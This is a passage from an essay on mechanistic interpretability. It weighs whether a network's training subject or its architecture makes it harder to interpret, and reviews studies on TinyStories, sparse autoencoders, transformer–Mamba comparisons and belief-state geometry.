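Lesia Semenova, Cynthia Rudin and Ronald Parr, in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2022), offer a general reason to expect good simple models. They consider the Rashomon set, which contains every model in some class whose loss is within a small tolerance θ of the best:

loss(model) ≤ loss(best model) + θ

The statistician Leo Breiman had borrowed the name Rashomon from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. If nearly optimal models make up a large share of the class, and simple models are scattered throughout it, at least one simple model is probably nearly optimal. For example, suppose that a class has a million models and that 100 of them, spread at random, are simple. If 5 per cent of all the models are nearly optimal, the chance that at least one simple model is nearly optimal is about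 99.4 per cent. If only one model in 100,000 is nearly optimal, that chance is about 0.1 per cent.

The argument fits much of the data that governments and banks use. For example, a list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts consult. Semenova, Rudin and Parr found that when the Rashomon set was large, quite different learning methods tended to reach similar accuracy. Semenova and colleagues later gave noise as one reason. When chance largely determines the outcomes, a complicated model can find little real pattern that a simple one misses, and it may fit accidents of the sample instead.

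Text is noisy too, but there is far more of it. In a table of 1,000 people, an accuracy of 70 per cent is uncertain by about 1.4 percentage points, so a model that scores half a point higher cannot be shown to be better. With a billion tokens of test text, researchers can reliably detect a difference of a thousandth of a bit per token. Differences this small reflect real knowledge. By the arithmetic in the first section, if a model lacks a thousand facts that would each save ten bits once in a million tokens, its loss is only 0.01 bits per token higher. A tolerance for extra loss that looks strict can therefore admit models that lack much of the knowledge in the text, and one strict enough to exclude them leaves a much smaller set of models.

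The assumption about scattering is also doubtful for neural networks. Shuffling a layer's units produces an enormous number of equally good networks, so the Rashomon set can be huge without containing anything more readable. Networks in which most weights are exactly zero take up no volume in the space of possible weights, so a random search would never find one. The sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues do belong to the Rashomon set, since they match a dense model's loss with smaller circuits. But the researchers reached them only by forcing training toward sparsity, which took a great deal of computing.

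## Changing the subject and the architecture one at a time

Experiments can test the floor claim. If the subject causes most of the difficulty, a network trained on simpler text should be easier to interpret than one with the same architecture trained on richer text, and a new architecture trained on the same text should be about as hard to interpret as the old one. If the architecture adds most of the difficulty, changing it should matter more than changing the text. Few studies change only one of the two, partly because simpler text lets researchers use much smaller networks.

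### Simple text

Eldan and Li (2023), in *TinyStories*, asked whether small language models write badly because English is hard or because ordinary training text covers too much. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories using only words that a typical three- or four-year-old understands. To keep the stories varied, they named three words in each request, such as "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient", picked at random from a list of about 1,500.

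They trained transformers with roughly 1 million to 80 million weights on the stories. These are some of the losses on new stories.

| Layers | Width 64 | Width 256 | Width 768 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.26 | 1.47 | 1.20 |
| 8 | 2.08 | 1.38 | 1.18 |
| 12 | 2.02 | 1.34 | 1.18 |

At the largest width, increasing the number of layers from 8 to 12 made no difference. A loss of 1.18 is a perplexity of about 3.3 if the losses are in nats, as is usual. A network with 2.5 million weights finished one story arguably better than GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion.

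Eldan and Li then used 20 stories to examine a few neurons in a network with 1 million weights. They took the first two neurons in the next-to-last layer, which amounts to a random choice because neuron order is arbitrary. One responded to pronouns that were the subject of a sentence, and the other to the action. The neuron with the strongest response in the whole network fired where a story introduced its main character. Using the same method, they found no apparent role for either of the first two neurons in a middle layer of GPT-2 XL.

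This fits the floor claim, but GPT-2 XL is also 1,500 times larger. Another weakness is that the test gave both networks only children's stories, so a neuron in GPT-2 XL that responds to contracts or football scores would have nothing clear to respond to. Eldan and Li present the evidence as preliminary and attribute the clarity mainly to the networks' small size. In a one-layer network, for instance, the attention heads feed the output directly. Some of the 16 heads attended to tokens at a fixed distance, while one linked "the" and "a" to "banana", the object the characters were looking for. On this account, simple text helps indirectly, by allowing a small network to write coherently.

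Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, came closer to changing only the text. After noticing that 59 per cent of the stories in TinyStories contain the phrase "once upon a time", they generated 2 million stories in simple English with more variety. They then trained two one-layer networks with 8 million weights each, one on each collection. Both networks used bilinear layers, so the researchers could read part of the computation from the weights as a table of about 10 million entries. Each entry shows how strongly one token raises another's score as the next token.

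The largest entries closely reflected the text. In the TinyStories network, the largest entry linked the start of a story to "once", and between 6 and 10 per cent of the 10,000 largest involved stray characters left by encoding errors. In the SimpleStories network, most of the top entries joined pieces of a single word, such as "anx" and "iety". Finke and colleagues call the second network more interpretable, but add that nothing yet replaces researchers' own judgement of how easy a model is to work with.

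The newer stories suit a school grade of about 3.1 by a standard readability formula, compared with 2.6 for TinyStories, and their content is more diverse. So a slightly richer subject gave a network that was no harder to interpret, and perhaps easier. The two collections are so similar that this is barely evidence against the floor claim. But it does show that a network may use some of its weights to model defects in its training text, which are not part of the subject.

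Finke and colleagues also trained models with 1.25 million to 35 million weights, but another language model graded the models' writing, and the paper gives no losses to compare. Many researchers choose simple stories because they assume the resulting networks will be simple. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025), for example, trains on TinyStories and does not expect highly intricate circuits. ARC's 432-weight network for finding the second-largest number is a reason not to take this expectation about the subject for granted.

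### Richer data in image networks

In an older study of image networks, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) measured interpretability from people's responses instead of a few hand-picked examples. They collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine networks. For each unit, a participant saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new images would activate it more, so guessing would be right half the time.

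When the examples were photographs, people were right about 80 per cent of the time for each of the nine networks, and the differences were mostly too small to be statistically significant. The networks differed in architecture, had from 6.8 million to 89 million weights, and correctly named what was in a picture about 60 to 85 per cent of the time. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, then almost a decade old, and the newest designs were slightly harder. The 80 per cent figure overstates how interpretable the networks are, because the two new images were extreme cases. When Zimmermann and colleagues chose less extreme ones, people did far worse.

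The floor claim predicts the small effect of architecture, but not the small effect of data. Two of the designs each had two versions, one trained on about 1 million labelled images and the other first trained on 400 million images from the web, which surely show a wider range of things. People found the units of both versions about equally easy to read, but the versions also differed in training method.

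A defender of the floor claim could reply that the study measured how hard one unit is to interpret, and that a richer subject may need more units without making each one harder. That is plausible, but the network would then be like the list of birthplaces, which gets longer without any row becoming harder to read.

### How many features a subject needs

Sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activity as a longer list of features, offer a way to estimate how many parts a complete account would have. Researchers call the list a dictionary. They train the autoencoder to rebuild the original activity from the few features that are active, by minimising, roughly,

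(squared error in rebuilding the activity) + λ × (sum of the feature activities)

where a larger λ makes fewer features active at once.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. Some of the clearest features responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, including pictures of it, or to discussions of brain science. Many others, which the researchers called dead, never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens.

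They also checked which chemical elements, cities, animals and foods had their own feature. A concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature if its frequency in text was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. This rule gives the thresholds in the last column.

| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Live | Even chance for a concept that occurs about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1 million | once in 1 million tokens |
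| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | once in 3 million tokens |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | once in 12 million tokens |

By the same rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live features to include one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. Claude 3 Sonnet can name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them in their largest dictionary.

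This is some of the best evidence that the subject makes the list of things to interpret very long, since a full inventory of a good model would have to include every rare concept it has learned. The missing boroughs also show that an inventory can look tidy and still leave out concepts the model has learned.

However, the count depends partly on the tool. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that researchers choose the size of the dictionary, which is distinct from the unknown number of features in the model. A model may also represent a rare concept by combining common ones. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

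The count can also be too high. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small autoencoders on points around a circle and found that they could cover it with 4, 8 or 24 features. With more features, each responded to a shorter arc, and the training score improved slightly. If a network represented the time of day as a position on a circle, counting the autoencoder's features could therefore give 24 where the network has one circular feature.

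Michaud and colleagues worked out when this would distort the count. In their model, the *i*-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/*i*^(1+α), and the error in rebuilding a feature falls as *n*^(−β) when the dictionary gives it *n* entries. If every feature is simply on or off, a dictionary with *N* entries finds the *N* most common ones, which fits the thresholds that Templeton and colleagues observed. But if β is smaller than α, the number of distinct features grows only as

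*N*^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, a dictionary ten times larger finds only about 5.4 times as many features. In one simulation, a single common feature whose error fell slowly took up most of the entries, and a dictionary of 100 million entries found only 3 million features. Michaud and colleagues could not determine whether real dictionaries behave like this. When the points in their small experiments also varied in distance from the centre, the autoencoders soon stopped dividing the shape further.

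### The same text in a transformer and in Mamba

Testing the other half of the prediction requires two architectures trained on the same text. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compares a 160-million-parameter Pythia transformer with a 130-million-parameter Mamba, a state-space model whose loss comes close to that of transformers. Both models use the same tokenizer and were trained on the Pile.

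Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on each layer of both models. They ran a million tokens through each model and, for every Pythia feature, found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most strongly with it. A correlation of 1 means the two features rise and fall together perfectly. They made two further comparisons to find out how much of any mismatch came from the architecture.

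| Features of a Pythia model compared with those of | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| The same Pythia, using a second set of autoencoders | 0.81 |
| A second Pythia, trained from a different random start | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

Changing the architecture lowered the average by only 0.02 more than a new random start did. Just retraining the autoencoders on the same model lowered it from 1 to 0.81. Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, and so twice as many candidate matches, which may have raised its score a little. Still, over 30 per cent of the Pythia features had a Mamba counterpart with a correlation above 0.95. Matching features also tended to appear at about the same relative depth in both models.

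The closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to one token, such as a punctuation mark or a suffix. Features for more complicated patterns usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, and they also matched less well between two Pythia models. So the agreement is strongest for the features that are easiest to describe. When Wang and colleagues compared individual neurons instead, they found almost no similarity.

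They also found circuits in Mamba for copying a repeated sequence that resemble a transformer's induction heads. But Mamba often writes information about a token into its memory only at the following position, so a researcher who expected to find it at the token itself, as in a transformer, would look in the wrong place.

*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, 2026) also finds broad agreement between the features of Mamba and a smaller Pythia. But Pythia had separate features for various formatting oddities, while Mamba combined unrelated ones in what Nagaraj calls "junk drawer" neurons. Nagaraj attributes this to Mamba's fixed-size memory. If that is right, architecture can make one model harder to interpret than another even when the two store much the same things.

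The results of a third comparison differ more sharply. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.78 between the activity of Mamba and transformer circuits, but only 0.23 between their functions, with just 5 per cent of features transferable. These results may still be compatible with those of Wang and colleagues, because a correlation between two features' activities measures only whether they respond to the same words, and features that do can still affect the rest of their networks differently.

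Interpretability methods seem to carry over between architectures better than such figures suggest. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), Gonçalo Paulo, Thomas Marshall and Nora Belrose applied three methods developed for transformers to Mamba and RWKV, another recurrent design. The first steers a model's behaviour by adding a fixed list of numbers to its internal activity. The second reads a provisional prediction from each layer, and the third recovers the right answer from inside a model trained to give wrong ones in certain situations. Most of this worked on the recurrent models too, and the researchers could use the models' compressed memory to improve steering.

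Researchers also found readable parts in recurrent networks before transformers existed. Barez and colleagues recount that in 2015 and 2016, researchers found single neurons in these networks that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Ten years later, Gao and colleagues found neurons for quotation marks in a sparse transformer. Tracking whether a quotation is open helps any model predict text that contains quotation marks.

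### Beliefs about a hidden state

With human text, nobody knows exactly what a model ought to represent. Adam Shai, Paul Riechers and colleagues avoided this problem by generating sequences from processes they defined themselves. Each process has hidden states that determine the probabilities of the next token, but the network receives only the tokens. The best possible predictor tracks how likely each hidden state is, given the tokens so far.

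For example, a process might have two hidden states, A and B. In state A, it produces the token x with probability 0.8 and y otherwise. In state B, it produces x with probability 0.2 and y otherwise. After each token, it switches states with probability 0.1. Someone who knows these rules but not the starting state would reason as follows.

1. Before the first token, A and B are equally likely.
2. The first token is x. That is four times as likely in A as in B, so the probability of having been in A rises to 0.8. Allowing for a possible switch, the probability of being in A now is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.
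3. The next token will therefore be x with probability 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.64.
4. If the second token is y, the probability of A falls to 0.43. If it is another x, the probability rises to 0.84.

The probability of A depends on the order of the tokens. It is 0.43 after x and then y, but 0.57 after y and then x. A network that only counted tokens would treat the two sequences alike and have a higher loss.

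With two hidden states, a belief is a single number, so all possible beliefs lie on a line. With three, a belief is a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai and colleagues used a three-state process whose possible beliefs form a fractal inside the triangle. They trained a transformer only to predict the next token, then found that a linear map from its internal activity to the triangle reproduced the fractal.

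Riechers, Thomas Elliott and Shai (2025) later trained both transformers and recurrent networks on known processes, including some that no ordinary hidden Markov model with finitely many states can describe. The networks represented the beliefs needed for prediction, and the geometry of those beliefs was largely independent of the architecture.

This strongly supports premise 1, because the researchers knew in advance what a good predictor had to distinguish and then found those distinctions in very different networks. But they could find them because they had written the process. Someone who saw the same activity without knowing the hidden states would not know which map to look for, and nobody has a list of the hidden states behind human text. The geometry also does not show how a network calculates each new belief from the previous one. Networks trained on modular addition used different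 algorithms for the same task.

### Convergence on one picture of the world

Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed in 2024 that the same thing happens with real data. Their Platonic Representation Hypothesis is that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, despite having different architectures and even when trained on different kinds of data.

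Much of Huh and colleagues' evidence comes from comparing which items different models represent as similar. They gave photographs to an image network and the captions to a language model, then listed the ten nearest neighbours of each item in each model. If a photograph of a harbour and its caption share two of their ten neighbours, they score 0.2. The alignment of the two models is the average score over all items. Better language models were more closely aligned with image networks, although the highest alignment was only about 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining difference from 1 was noise or a real difference between the models.

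Later tests give mixed results. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Rishi Jha and colleagues learned to translate one text model's representations into another's without any matched pairs of examples. That would be very hard if the two models did not arrange meanings similarly. But *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), by Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić, shows that some similarity scores rise just because networks get wider or deeper. Correcting for this removed most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry. Different models still placed many of the same items near each other, but the distances between those items were not similar across models.

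Even complete convergence would not make two networks equally easy to read. For example, a layer might have two units, the first representing "French" and the second "cookery". A French text gives the activity (1, 0) and an English recipe gives (0, 1). Rotating the layer by 45 degrees, and adjusting the next layer to match, changes these activities to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The distances between texts stay the same, so any score that compares the original and rotated networks by neighbours or distances would be perfect. But the second unit now responds equally to French and to cookery, and someone reading the units one by one would find it much harder to say what it represents.

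Sparse autoencoders can undo a simple rotation like this one, and they may find the same features in both versions. This makes them useful for comparing architectures, but the comparison then leaves out part of the difference a reader would face. Korznikov and colleagues' sparse and dense layers are a real example of such a difference. Shared content therefore supports premise 1, which concerns what a model must encode. How easily people can read that content also depends on how many units carry each feature and how the features interact.

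### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies varies both the subject and the architecture while measuring how much effort interpretation takes. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's results come closest. Their rates for single weights that passed the stricter test are listed below by training text, with standard errors.

| Training text | Dense transformer | Weight-sparse transformer |
|---|---|---|
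| Simple stories | 1.5% ± 0.6 | 9.6% ± 1.1 |
| Python code | Not tested | 15.0% ± 1.7 |
| General text | 0.4% ± 0.3 | Not tested |

For the simple stories, sparse training raised the rate by 8 percentage points, more than six times the uncertainty in the difference. The two dense models differed by only about 1 point, which chance could explain, although the looser test showed a clearer difference on one new sample of text. The text may well matter, but the constraint on the weights matters more in these figures. The two dense models also differ in size and design, and the sparse and dense story models were not matched in loss.

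The sparse models also have more weights with a large effect on the loss, and roughly a quarter of those passed the stricter test. The dense models have hardly any such weights, and those rarely passed. A designer can apparently concentrate a network's computation in fewer weights that are easier to interpret, while the subject stays the same.

A proper experiment would fill in the whole table, and could add a column for Mamba. Within each row, every network would use the same tokenizer and train until it reached the same loss. Losses would be hard to compare between rows because children's stories are more predictable than an encyclopaedia. The researchers would compare architectures within each row, then check whether the differences between them change from row to row. They would also need small and large networks in each row, because the TinyStories results could be due to easy text,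 small networks or both.

Researchers would ask the same questions about every network, testing skills that both kinds of text require, such as matching a pronoun to a name or closing a quotation. They would measure how much work it takes to reach an explanation that passes a strict test of faithfulness, such as one in which an adversary chooses which of the parts left out of the explanation to delete. These researchers should not have designed any of the architectures.

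Suppose that explaining a pronoun takes 100 connections in a dense network trained on simple stories and 10 in a sparse one. If the numbers for general text were 200 and 20, the architecture would change the difficulty tenfold and the subject only twofold. If they were 200 and 180, sparse training would lose almost all its advantage on the richer subject, and the sparse network would be using close to the fewest connections possible for any design, or at least for that one. Training a sparse model of general text to the same loss as a good dense one would be expensive, but a small version of the experiment would show whether the gap between them grows or shrinks as the subject gets richer.
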